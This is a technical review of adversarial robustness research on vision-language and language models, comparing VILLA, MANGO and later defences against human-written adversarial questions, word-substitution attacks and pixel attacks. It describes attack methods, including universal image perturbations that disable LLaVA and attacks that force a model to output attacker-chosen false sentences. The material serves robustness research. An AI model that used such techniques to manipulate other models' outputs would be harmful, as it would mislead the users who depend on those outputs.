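Nearly half of VILLA-base's gain over UNITER-base across the nine benchmarks comes from VQA-LOL Supplement. All the questions in that benchmark are yes/no, so UNITER-base's score of 50.00% is no better than guessing. On the other eight benchmarks, VILLA-base gained an average of 0.86 points, nearly the same as its 0.89-point gain on ordinary VQA.

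Supplement contains questions that are close in meaning but have different answers. Li and colleagues suggest that VILLA's perturbed embeddings act like extra training questions of this kind. This seems to conflict with the training objective, which trains the model to give the *same* answer at nearby points. Gaussian text noise also raised UNITER's score on this benchmark by 4.59 points, so much of the gain probably doesn't depend on adversarial perturbations.

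VILLA-large's gain of 4.36 points over UNITER-large on VQA-Introspect may also overstate the benefit of adversarial training. UNITER-large answered slightly fewer of the reasoning questions correctly than UNITER-base did (72.99% against 73.33%), which suggests that the baseline run was unusually weak.

### What would higher clean accuracy predict?

UNITER-large is more accurate than UNITER-base without any adversarial training, so the difference between their scores on each benchmark shows roughly how much that score changes when clean accuracy rises. On the VQA v2 validation set, UNITER-large scored 2.26 points higher than UNITER-base, VILLA-base 0.93 higher and MANGO-base 0.83 higher. The expected changes below are the differences between the two UNITER models, scaled down in proportion to the smaller gains of VILLA-base and MANGO-base.

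| Benchmark | VILLA-base, expected | VILLA-base, actual | MANGO-base, expected | MANGO-base, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Rephrasings | +1.3 | +0.79 | +1.1 | +1.24 |
| VQA-LOL Compose | +1.7 | +0.36 | +1.5 | +1.68 |
| VQA-LOL Supplement | +2.4 | +6.17 | +2.2 | +6.49 |
| IV-VQA (lower is better) | −0.1 | −1.40 | −0.1 | −1.15 |
| CV-VQA (lower is better) | −1.7 | −2.39 | −1.5 | −2.56 |
| VQA-CP v2 | +1.7 | −0.54 | +1.5 | +0.59 |

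A larger model differs in more than its accuracy, and each score comes from one run, so differences of a few tenths are not meaningful. VILLA did clearly better than expected on Supplement and IV-VQA, and clearly worse on Compose and VQA-CP v2. MANGO did about as well as expected on reworded questions and Compose, even though Li and colleagues had added masking and tuned it for each benchmark.

### Edited images

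The IV-VQA result is the best evidence that the training does more than raise accuracy. When the editing program removes an irrelevant object from the image, UNITER-base changes 8.47% of its answers and VILLA-base changes 7.07%. UNITER-large has much higher clean accuracy but still changes 8.20%.

VILLA's answers changed less often than UNITER's, but they were not more accurate. The edits turned 3.89% of UNITER-base's answers from right to wrong and 2.60% from wrong to right, a net loss of 1.29%. For VILLA-base the figures were 3.48% and 2.16%, a net loss of 1.32%. VILLA also switched less often from one wrong answer to another. VILLA-base's accuracy on the benchmark was slightly lower than UNITER-base's (82.87% against 83.35%), and VILLA-large's was lower than UNITER-large's (84.79% against 85.86%).

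VILLA's answers are more stable under edits, but the edits reduce its accuracy about as much as they do without adversarial training. The KL term would be expected to have this effect, because it also penalises changes in prediction that correct a wrong answer.

CV-VQA is a useful check because a model that always kept its old answer would fail every time. VILLA-base failed less often than UNITER-base, so its stability does not seem to come from ignoring the image. VILLA-large failed slightly more often than UNITER-large, but the difference is fewer than 40 of the benchmark's roughly 4,000 pairs.

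### Shifted answers

In VQA-CP v2, the common answers to each of 65 question types differ between the training and test sets. For example, if most objects in the training questions are white and most in the test questions are blue, a model that has learned to guess "white" will do badly.

VILLA lowered accuracy here, from 46.93% to 46.39% with the base model and from 50.98% to 49.10% with the large one. The smaller drop could be chance, since UNITER-base's own score differs by 0.36 points between two of Li and colleagues' tables. The 1.88-point drop is less likely to be chance.

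Li and colleagues suggest that VILLA's example-specific perturbations do not regularise strongly enough for this dataset. That could explain why VILLA failed to help, but not why it lowered accuracy. The KL term may have caused the drop, because it penalises changed predictions and so helps to preserve any preference the model has learned for "white". Li and colleagues set the weight of MANGO's KL term to zero only for this benchmark, presumably because the term didn't help, and MANGO raised accuracy at both model sizes.

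The GQA-OOD results suggest the opposite. Models train on ordinary GQA questions, then are tested separately on questions with common answers and questions with rare ones. VILLA-base gained 1.41 points on rare answers and 0.23 on common ones, while VILLA-large gained 1.98 on rare answers and 1.44 on common ones. A regulariser that slightly weakens a model's reliance on common answers could produce this pattern. But the test has only about 3,000 questions, so the base model's overall gain of 0.68 points amounts to about 20 more correct answers.

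### Questions written to fool a model

The questions in all nine benchmarks were fixed before VILLA was tested, and none were chosen because a model had failed on them. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* introduced a harder test, AdVQA, in which people look for a model's mistakes. Annotators looked at an image and questioned MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA Challenge, until it answered wrongly or they had tried at least ten questions. Two other people then checked that the answer was wrong and that the question required the image and could be answered from it. A third person settled any disagreement. Finally, ten people supplied correct answers.

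Fooling the system took about five tries and four minutes on average. The first version of the dataset, from June 2021, had 28,522 questions, and the published version has 46,807. The researchers fine-tuned each model with three random seeds. The table gives each model's average accuracy and, for the first version of the dataset, the standard deviation across seeds.

| Model | VQA v2, first version | AdVQA, first version | VQA v2, published | AdVQA, published |
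|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER-base | 71.87 ± 0.01 | 25.16 ± 0.49 | 70.67 | 27.56 |
| VILLA-base | 70.94 ± 1.25 | 25.14 ± 0.93 | 71.17 | 27.55 |
| UNITER-large | 73.57 ± 0.21 | 26.94 ± 0.31 | 73.58 | 29.66 |
| VILLA-large | 72.29 ± 0.39 | 25.79 ± 0.46 | 72.02 | 28.59 |
| BERT, question only | 39.47 ± 2.92 | 26.90 ± 0.36 | 43.59 | 30.24 |
| Commonest answer for the question type | – | 27.39 | – | 31.86 |

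VILLA shows no advantage on AdVQA. VILLA-base and UNITER-base score about the same, and VILLA-large scores more than a point below UNITER-large, a larger difference than variation between random seeds would easily explain.

This is still weak evidence that adversarial training makes a model easier to fool, because VILLA-large was also behind on ordinary VQA, by 1.28 points in the first version, whereas Gan and colleagues had found it 0.87 points ahead. Whatever went wrong in the new run probably lowered both scores. The fine-tuning may have been unstable, since VILLA-base varied by 1.25 points between seeds on VQA, far more than UNITER-base.

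It is also unclear whether the fine-tuning was adversarial. According to the supplement, the researchers started from the released pretrained models and used the settings in each model's code repository, but they don't specify the kind of fine-tuning. They give one training time, about two hours, for both UNITER and VILLA. Adversarial fine-tuning should take much longer, which hints that they used ordinary fine-tuning, though the figure is rough. If so, they tested only VILLA's adversarial pretraining, which usually contributes less to its gain than adversarial fine-tuning does.

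The scores are also close to what is possible without the image. BERT, which never sees the image, did about as well as UNITER-large, and so did a rule that gives the most common answer for each type of question ("no" for yes/no questions, "2" for numbers). People scored about 90%. When models do no better than such a rule, small differences between their scores are weak evidence about robustness.

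The researchers suggest that VILLA may be more robust to machine-generated attacks than to human ones. They tested only the human ones.

### A second test, with UNITER as the target

Li, Lei and colleagues, three of whom had worked on both VILLA and MANGO, built a similar benchmark, AVQA, in *Adversarial VQA* (2021). For each question, annotators had up to five tries to fool a model chosen at random from UNITER-base, UNITER-large and LXMERT. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers retrained the models on the questions collected so far and had annotators attack them again. They collected 243,000 questions about 37,900 images, and a successful attack still took fewer than two tries on average.

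The VILLA models tested on AVQA were both pretrained and fine-tuned adversarially. With ordinary training data, VILLA-base scored 19.68% and UNITER-base 18.81%. But annotators had kept questions that UNITER or LXMERT got wrong, which puts UNITER at a disadvantage. An older model that the annotators never targeted scored 19.71%, even though its accuracy on ordinary VQA was about five points lower than UNITER-base's. VILLA-base's lead may therefore come largely from not having been a target. In the supplement to *Adversarial VQA*, VILLA-large scored 20.42%, slightly below UNITER-large's 20.55%.

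When the researchers added AVQA questions to the training data, VILLA-base scored 26.08% on AVQA against 24.10%. It also led by 1.62 points on ordinary VQA in that comparison, so most of its 1.98-point lead on AVQA could again reflect higher general accuracy.

Li, Lei and colleagues think perturbed embeddings help so little because they hardly change the kinds of questions and objects the model trains on. They examined 900 of the AVQA questions by hand. About 30% required counting, 15% reading text in the image, and many others depended on common sense or relations between objects. These questions expose missing skills rather than sensitivity to small changes. If an annotator asks for the brand name printed on the surfboard, and the detector's vector for the board does not encode the letters, training UNITER to tolerate noise in that vector will not help it read them.

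Adding AVQA questions to ordinary training data also raised UNITER-base's accuracy on VQA-Rephrasings from 64.56% to 65.42%, about as much as VILLA did. More varied training questions can thus match VILLA on reworded questions, but they did not match it on edited images, where the share of changed answers on IV-VQA stayed at 8.4%. (Judging by the scores, that table's headings for IV-VQA and CV-VQA appear to be swapped.)

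The same researchers also tried three programs that automatically reword questions to make a model fail, which is closer to what VILLA's reviewers had asked about. The programs often changed the correct answer or chose a synonym that didn't fit the image, such as "skylights" for a window. The researchers published a comparison of the programs' success rates but no separate results for VILLA.

### Newer models

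Later models do much better on these benchmarks without embedding-space adversarial training. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a three-billion-parameter Google model, on VQA v2. With standard fine-tuning, it scored 86.29% on the validation set, 78.90% on VQA-Rephrasings and 49.82% on AdVQA. It still scored more than seven points lower on reworded questions than on the validation set, and it was far below people on AdVQA.

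They also compared several methods for making fine-tuning more robust, none of which perturbs embeddings. SPD, which did best on ordinary questions, keeps selected layers close to their pretrained weights. It added 1.10 points on VQA v2, 0.58 on reworded questions and 1.08 on AdVQA. As with VILLA, the gain was smaller on reworded questions than on ordinary ones, so a regulariser can produce this pattern without perturbing inputs.

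## When does tolerance of perturbed embeddings extend to changed pixels or words?

A model that gives the right answer for every embedding within some distance of the original also withstands any attack on the pixels or words that moves the embeddings no further than that. An attack that moves them further may or may not succeed. Protection therefore depends on how far the training perturbations reach and how far an attacker can move the embeddings.

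### The coverage condition

Let g be the part of the system that turns a photograph x into region features. In UNITER this is the frozen detector. Suppose an attacker can change the photograph to any x′ within a distance r, and the rest of the model answers correctly for all features within a distance ρ of g(x). The attack must fail if

$$\|g(x') - g(x)\| \le \rho \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le r$$

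The ball of radius ρ then covers every change in the features that the attacker can cause.

Nobody can check every x′, but a bound on how much g stretches distances would do instead. If two images never end up more than L times as far apart in feature space as they were in pixels, an attack of length r moves the features by at most Lr. Coverage then follows from

$$L\,r \le \rho$$

For example, if L is 2 and the attack has length 0.1, the features move by at most 0.2. A ball of radius 0.25 covers any such movement, but a ball of radius 0.15 may not.

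The model also has to be right throughout the ball, and adversarial training doesn't guarantee this. It lowers the loss only at the points the search visits, and only around training examples. VILLA uses three search steps, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks trained with few steps had very irregular loss surfaces and broke easily under stronger attacks.

### The numbers for VILLA

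A typical pixel attack may change every colour value in a photograph by up to 4/255 of its full range. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values, so the whole change can be as long as

$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

For a photograph of 600 by 1,000 pixels, the same attack could reach a length of 21.

In VQA fine-tuning, VILLA trains on perturbations that move at most 0.002 from their random start. If we ignore the random start, ρ is about 0.002, so L would have to be below 0.002/6.1, or about 0.0003.

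A detector with L at 0.0003 would be remarkably insensitive. If the surfboard fills 5% of the small photograph and is repainted from pure blue to pure red, about 5,000 colour values change by their full range, a total distance of about 71. All the region features together could then move by at most about 0.02. The detector was trained partly to predict attributes such as colour, so its features very probably respond more strongly than this.

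The random start makes the ball larger, but Gan and colleagues don't report its radius. FreeLB's original radii ranged from 0.15 to 0.6, according to *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. If VILLA's radius had been 0.6, a model that was correct throughout the ball would resist the attack for any L up to about 0.1.

However, VILLA would have explored very little of such a ball. The random start would be about 0.35 long, but because it has 73,728 coordinates, it would typically extend only about 0.0013 along any given direction. Adding the search would bring the perturbation to only about 0.003 in the most harmful direction. With the longest steps that Gan and colleagues used, 0.1 for the large model on VCR, the search reaches 0.2 and the limit on L relaxes to about 0.03.

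A pixel attack may fail even when the condition isn't met, because L is the greatest stretch for any image in any direction, and a particular attack may move the features much less. The model may also stay correct far outside the ball. When the IV-VQA program erased a whole object from a photograph, ordinary UNITER-base kept more than 91% of its answers, although such an edit must move the features much further than 0.002.

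The failed condition means that VILLA's training provides no guarantee against pixel attacks. Attacking the pixels, rerunning the detector and measuring how far the features moved would be more informative, but Gan and colleagues did not do this.

### When the detector changes its boxes

No finite L exists for a detector like Faster R-CNN. The detector scores candidate boxes and keeps only some, so a tiny change in a score can add or remove a whole vector. Suppose it keeps boxes that score at least 0.2 and gives the surfboard 0.201. A pixel change that lowers the score to 0.199 removes the surfboard from the transformer's input. The closer the score is to the threshold, the smaller the pixel change has to be, but the jump in the features stays the same size.

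Keeping a fixed number of boxes, as LXMERT does, doesn't prevent these jumps. If the 36th and 37th boxes have almost equal scores, a faint change can swap them. The detector also discards boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one, so a small change in the scores can replace a box around the board with one that also includes the man's arm.

Some of these jumps are harmless. UNITER gets the position of each box from its coordinates, not its place in the list, so reordering the same boxes doesn't affect the answer. A fair measure of distance would match up the boxes before comparing them, although matching can't restore a box that has disappeared.

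VILLA's perturbations don't prepare the model for a missing or displaced box. MANGO's masking, which replaces some region features with zeros, is closer to what happens when the detector misses an object. This may be one reason masking helped on some benchmarks, though nobody designed those benchmarks to attack the detector.

For a given photograph, g may still be continuous under changes small enough that no score crosses a threshold. The coverage condition could then hold for that photograph under a weak attack. Models that take image patches directly don't select boxes, so they could have a finite L, but it may be large.

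### What a larger ball costs

An engineer could simply enlarge ρ until the ball covered the attack. Consider two photographs that differ only in the colour of the board, with features a distance d apart. If ρ is more than d/2, the balls around them overlap, and training demands both "blue" and "red" for the same features. Coverage without this contradiction requires

$$L\,r \le \rho < \frac{d}{2}$$

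With d = 1 and Lr = 0.4, any radius from 0.4 to 0.5 would work. If the attack can actually move the features by 0.6, no radius works, because a ball with a radius below 0.6 misses some attacks and one with a radius above 0.5 includes points that belong to both answers.

Training on attacked pixels might still succeed in that case, because the overlap may contain only vectors that no photograph produces. For example, the detector's region features are averages of values that can't be negative, but a perturbation can make a zero negative. Embedding training uses some of the model's capacity on such vectors, which never occur in pixel training.

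Even without an overlap, a large ball can lower clean accuracy, so researchers who tune for clean accuracy will tend to choose a ball too small to cover real attacks.

### A proof for linear models

Fu and Wang (2026) wanted to explain why training chat models on perturbed embeddings helps them refuse harmful requests written in ordinary tokens. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, they prove a link between embedding and token perturbations for a much simpler model.

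Their model is a transformer with linear attention, and its task is regression. Each prompt contains N solved examples, which are pairs of a vector x and a number y = wᵀx, followed by a query vector whose y the model has to predict. The weights w differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples. An embedding matrix W turns each x into Wx. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big|\hat{y}_\theta(Wx_1+\delta_1,\dots,Wx_N+\delta_N,\,Wx_q) - y_q\big|^2$$

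where every example's embedding has its own perturbation δᵢ and the query's embedding has none.

The attack on the trained model instead changes the last few example vectors x, before the embedding matrix is applied. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the model's error under this attack, and the limit falls as the training radius ε grows.

The limit also depends on the singular values of W, which are the factors by which W stretches vectors in different directions. The largest singular value is the L of the coverage condition, because the map x → Wx can't stretch any change by more. Suppose the singular values are 2 and 0.5, and the attacker can make input changes of length up to 1. These changes can move the embedding by up to 2, so the ball needs a radius of 2. In the weakly stretched direction, that radius corresponds to an input change of length 4, four times what the attacker can make.

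A ball would fit the attack better if W stretched all directions about equally. This may help explain why Fu and Wang's limit favours singular values that are neither too large nor too small. They trained six real language models with an added penalty on the variance of the singular values, and report a better balance between safety and usefulness under six attacks.

The proof supports the idea that embedding perturbations can protect against changed inputs, but it covers a very favourable setting, in which the inputs are continuous and the embedding is a single linear map with no thresholds. An upper limit on the error can also fall while the error itself stays the same.

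### How far a word swap moves an embedding

A language model's embedding layer is also linear if each token is represented as a one-hot vector. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use this to argue that if a model fails under small changes to its embedding weights, it must also be vulnerable to changed inputs. If the embedding matrix can produce any vector, some change to the input has the same effect as the change to the weights.

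However, that input could be 0.9 times the embedding of "colour" plus 0.3 times that of "boat" minus 0.2 times that of "the", which nobody can type. So although the argument establishes that a harmful continuous input exists, there may be no harmful sentence.

A real attacker has to replace the whole word. If two embeddings both have length ℓ and their cosine similarity is c, the distance between them is

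$$\ell\sqrt{2-2c}$$

Unrelated words with a similarity of 0 are about 1.41ℓ apart. Even near-synonyms with a similarity of 0.9 are 0.45ℓ apart.

Zhu and colleagues used a radius of 1% of the length of the whole sentence's embeddings to check whether their search for the largest rise in loss was reliable. For 30 tokens whose embeddings each have length ℓ, that radius is about 0.055ℓ. Replacing a single word with the near-synonym would move the embeddings eight times as far. The swap would fall within the radius only if the cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings were above 0.998.

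Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes that are impossible in text. But it is strictly stronger only if its radius is large enough to include the text edits. With a smaller radius, each adversary can make changes that the other can't.

Swapping several words moves the embeddings further. If 13 words each move by the same distance, the total Euclidean distance is √13, or about 3.6, times the distance for one word. Misspellings can also change the number of tokens, because a tokeniser often splits an unfamiliar word into several fragments. All the later tokens then shift to new positions, and no small perturbation of the original sequence can reproduce that shift.

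Enlarging the ball has the same drawback for words as for images. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" before adversarial training. Training with a ball around "good" large enough to include "bad" would teach a film-review classifier to treat the two words alike.

### Word-substitution attacks

These distances suggest that training on small perturbations should protect little against word swaps. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, using AG News, where the model identifies the topic of a news item, and the IMDB film reviews.

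The tests used three attacks. TextFooler replaces important words with others that have similar word vectors. TextBugger combines word swaps with small spelling changes, and BERT-Attack uses BERT to generate replacements. Each attack could change up to 30% of the words in a news item (about 13 words on average) and up to 10% of those in a review (about 21). It could try at most 50 replacements per word, and the altered text had to meet a minimum similarity to the original.

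The table gives clean accuracy on the full test sets and accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts from each. "Altered sentences" means ordinary training with attacked texts added to the data. FreeLB++ is the researchers' version of FreeLB. It removes the radius and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AG News* | | | | |
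| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| Altered sentences | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |
| *IMDB* | | | | |
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Altered sentences | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
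| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler by 12.5 points on AG News and 19.1 on IMDB, while clean accuracy rose by less than a point. Better general accuracy can't account for a difference this large, so some tolerance of perturbed embeddings extends to changed words, even with a bounded search. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than VILLA's results on reworded questions, where accuracy rose no more than it did on the original questions.

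FreeLB++ did even better, except against BERT-Attack on AG News, where it scored 2.1 points below FreeLB. With only 1,000 texts, that difference could be chance. But TextFooler still made FreeLB++ misclassify nearly half the texts it had originally classified correctly.

### How much does the size of the search matter?

Without a radius, the number of steps limits the perturbation, because t steps of length α can move it at most tα. Li, Xu and colleagues varied t and found that clean accuracy on AG News was highest at 5 steps, while accuracy under attack was highest at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD. Beyond those points both kinds of accuracy fell, probably because the perturbed embeddings no longer resembled the original text.

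So an engineer tuning for clean accuracy would have stopped at 5 steps and missed some of the protection. This matters for VILLA because Gan and colleagues cared mainly about clean accuracy.

Li, Xu and colleagues also kept the number of steps fixed and varied the radius:

| Radius | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 95.4 | 30.5 |
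| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 95.5 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 94.9 | 45.8 |
| None | 95.2 | 45.2 | 94.9 | 45.8 |

The last two rows are identical, so the search evidently never moved further than 1. A larger radius clearly helped against TextFooler. Li, Xu and colleagues say it also raised clean accuracy, but FreeLB's clean accuracy fell from 95.5 to 94.9 as the radius grew from 0.1 to 1. The drop is small, but one would expect a larger ball to lower clean accuracy. Against BERT-Attack, FreeLB did slightly worse with the largest radius (42.5) than with the smallest (43.6).

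The comparison may exaggerate how much FreeLB++ improves on the original FreeLB. Li, Xu and colleagues give 0.01 as FreeLB's usual radius, which is far below the original range of 0.15 to 0.6. FreeLB's score of 31.6 in their main results also fits a small radius. With the original radii, FreeLB would probably have scored between 36 and 46 against TextFooler.

We can infer little about VILLA from these results. FreeLB's original steps were 0.025 to 0.15 long, which is 25 to 150 times longer than VILLA's steps for VQA. UNITER's answers may also depend on the image, which the word attacks don't change.

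### Covering the synonyms directly

Some researchers replace the ball with a region that fits the attack more closely. DNE and ASCC, two methods in the same comparison, perturb each word's embedding during training only within the region spanned by the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. This region meets the coverage condition by design, as long as the attacker uses the same synonyms.

When DNE's training used the attacker's list of synonyms, the model scored 44.9% under TextFooler on AG News. With a different list, it scored 28.7%. ASCC's score fell from 39.0% to 28.2% after the same change. The two lists overlapped considerably, so even partial gaps in coverage lowered scores sharply. FreeLB++ used no synonyms and scored 51.5%, which suggests that a general search can be more useful than training on a synonym list, sometimes even when that list matches the attacker's.

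All these accuracy figures depend on the attack as well as the model. SAFER, another defence in the comparison, makes many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the predictions. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the model's scores for each label, but 78.6% when it took a vote among the predicted labels. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack, which uses small changes in the scores to decide which words to replace. Voting hides those changes, so the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer. FreeLB++ doesn't hide its scores, but a more thorough attack could still lower its 51.5% accuracy, which was measured against a greedy search with a limited number of attempts.

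### Mixed results with a larger model

The 2026 study that lists FreeLB's radii also tested FreeLB on the language model Llama 3 8B. The attacks combined TextFooler, TextBugger, simple typing errors and PWWS, which swaps synonyms from a dictionary. The tasks were fact checking (FEVER), questions about social situations (SIQA), questions that require combining facts from several texts (HotpotQA) and common-sense questions (CSQA).

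| Dataset | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.76 | 24.46 | 76.33 | 67.29 |
| SIQA | 52.60 | 40.60 | 82.14 | 65.03 |
| HotpotQA | 44.00 | 50.99 | 46.77 | 43.76 |
| CSQA | 68.14 | 48.03 | 74.11 | 22.11 |

FreeLB raised accuracy under attack on two datasets and lowered it on the other two. On CSQA, which has five options per question, accuracy under attack fell almost to the level of guessing. The researchers conclude that the benefit of continuous perturbations transfers inconsistently to attacks on tokens.

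The two improvements are also less clear than they look, because FreeLB raised clean accuracy by 25 points on FEVER and 30 on SIQA. These gains are many times larger than usual for FreeLB, so the undefended model may have been fine-tuned less effectively. On SIQA, the attacks lowered the FreeLB model's accuracy by 17 points and the undefended model's by only 12. FreeLB reduced the drop in accuracy from the attacks only on FEVER.

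These figures may not be fully reliable. The undefended model scored higher on HotpotQA under attack than without it, which is hard to explain. For models that always answer, accuracy and the attack's success rate should add up to 100%, but for FreeLB on FEVER they add up to 110%. If the success rate is correct, accuracy under attack was 57.29%, which would still be a large improvement.

On FEVER, the undefended model scored 35.04% under TextFooler and 20.37% under PWWS, but only 11.72% with typing errors and 2.36% under TextBugger. Spelling changes were thus the most harmful. Embedding perturbations also imitate them least well, because spelling changes can alter how a word splits into tokens.

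FreeLB added only slight protection against attack on subjects outside the training data. On questions about climate science, accuracy under attack rose from 27.00% to 34.20%. On 80 questions about aerospace engineering, clean accuracy rose from 49.00% to 62.52%, but accuracy under attack barely changed, from 45.00% to 45.45%. All these models used FreeLB's original three steps, so a longer search like FreeLB++'s might have given more protection.

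## What makes a vision-language model withstand attacked images?

An attacker can change the image as well as the question. Small pixel changes defeat most vision-language models not trained to resist them, even those that first divide the image into regions.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, tested whether locating regions in an image helps protect a model from attack. One of their targets was DenseCap, which draws boxes around parts of a photograph and writes a caption for each. With full access to the model, they tried to make it produce each of five false captions for each of 1,000 photographs. In all but 17 of the 5,000 cases, at least one of the model's top five captions came close to the false one.

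The attack was designed to leave the boxes where they were. In one example, DenseCap still found the plates in a photograph but labelled them "a window on a building". An attacker can therefore cause a wrong label without moving or removing a box, by changing what the model computes from it.

Xu and colleagues' attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against two VQA models. Those attacks could change the pixels by an average (root mean square) of up to 20, presumably out of 255 brightness levels, much more than later researchers allowed.

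### Attacks on transformers

*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) introduced Co-Attack, which alters the image and the text together. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) includes results for Co-Attack on ALBEF, a transformer that matches images with captions. When ALBEF had to find the caption for an image, changing only the text succeeded in 9.18% of cases, changing only the image in 75.50%, and changing both in 77.16%. The altered images succeeded in only 4.64% of cases against TCL, a different model.

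The attack most relevant to VILLA is in *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (Guan, Ding and colleagues, 2024), because LXMERT was one of its four targets. LXMERT and VisualBERT, another target, both use region features, and Guan and colleagues apparently perturbed these features directly. With a limit of 8/255 per coordinate, the attack made LXMERT fail on 55.50% of the VQA questions it had answered correctly.

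If that limit applied to the features, the perturbation could have a length of up to 8.5 across 36 boxes. That is more than 4,000 times the distance VILLA's search covers in VQA fine-tuning, so VILLA's training would have covered only a tiny part of the space this attack could use.

Guan and colleagues also altered pixels, using two models that take image patches, and then gave the altered photographs and questions to the detector-based models. These attacks could replace up to three words as well. VisualBERT failed on 80.76% of the questions it had answered correctly before, and LXMERT on 82.62%. Word changes designed for each model had succeeded in only 37.68% of cases for VisualBERT and 59.45% for LXMERT, so the pixel changes probably caused many of the failures.

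The success rates may be somewhat too high, because some of the alterations may have changed the correct answer to the question. Volunteers rated how well the altered questions kept their meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages for the four models ranged from only 0.42 to 0.60.

VILLA and MANGO were not tested against pixel attacks in their original papers or in these later studies. *VLATTACK* (2023), for example, covers BLIP, CLIP, ViLT, OFA and UniTAB. VILLA's resistance to attacked images is therefore unknown.

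### Perturbing features or keeping them stable

More recent defences mostly concern multimodal language models such as LLaVA. LLaVA uses CLIP's vision encoder to turn an image into a set of vectors. A small network converts these vectors to the length of word embeddings, and a language model processes them together with the question. The encoder normally stays frozen, like UNITER's detector.

Attacking the vision encoder alone can disable the whole model. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a single pattern, designed to work on any photograph, that cut LLaVA-1.5's VQA v2 score from 80.0 to 0.3.

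Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, therefore trained the encoder itself. Their method is called FARE, short for "fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings", but it works very differently from VILLA. VILLA perturbs the features and trains the later layers to tolerate the change. FARE perturbs the pixels and trains the encoder to keep its features the same:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{i} \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

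Here xᵢ is a photograph, and z is a copy in which no colour value has changed by more than ε. The symbol φ is the encoder being trained, and φ_orig is a frozen copy of the original encoder.

Suppose the original encoder represents the beach photograph as (1, 0), and an attack changes this to (0.2, 0.9). The squared distance between them is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. If the trained encoder represents the attacked photograph as (0.9, 0.1), the loss falls to 0.02. The unaltered photograph is also one of the allowed copies, so a low loss keeps its features close to the originals too. Engineers can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model.

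In terms of the coverage condition, VILLA is designed to enlarge the ball of features that the model can tolerate, while FARE is designed to reduce how far an attacker can move the features. FARE's approach helps because later layers can't recover information that the encoder has lost. If an attack gives a blue surfboard exactly the same features as a red one, the later layers can't tell them apart, however they are trained.

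FARE would be harder to apply to UNITER's detector than to CLIP's encoder because a pixel change can add or remove a detected box, leaving the clean and attacked images without matching sets of vectors to compare.

Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps per image and went through ImageNet twice, without using its labels. This took about 0.2% as much computation as training CLIP.

### How well FARE works

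The main alternative was TeCoA, an earlier method that also perturbs pixels. It trains the encoder to match each attacked ImageNet photograph with the text for its correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". TeCoA's loss has no term that keeps the features close to those of the original encoder, so LLaVA's language model may receive features it can't use well.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQA v2 with each encoder in place of the original. Superscripts 2 and 4 mark training limits of 2/255 and 4/255.

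| Vision encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE² | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE⁴ | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE outperforms TeCoA here mostly in clean accuracy. Their accuracies under attack are close, and each was measured on only 500 images, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

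Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, such as false financial news. They tested six sentences on 25 images each. At both attack strengths, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none succeeded with FARE⁴.

These results support the claim that FARE blocks hidden attacks of this kind, at least for perturbations up to 4/255. But stopping an attacker from forcing one exact sentence is easier than keeping the model's answers correct. Attacks that aimed only to cause wrong answers still cut FARE⁴'s VQA accuracy by more than half.

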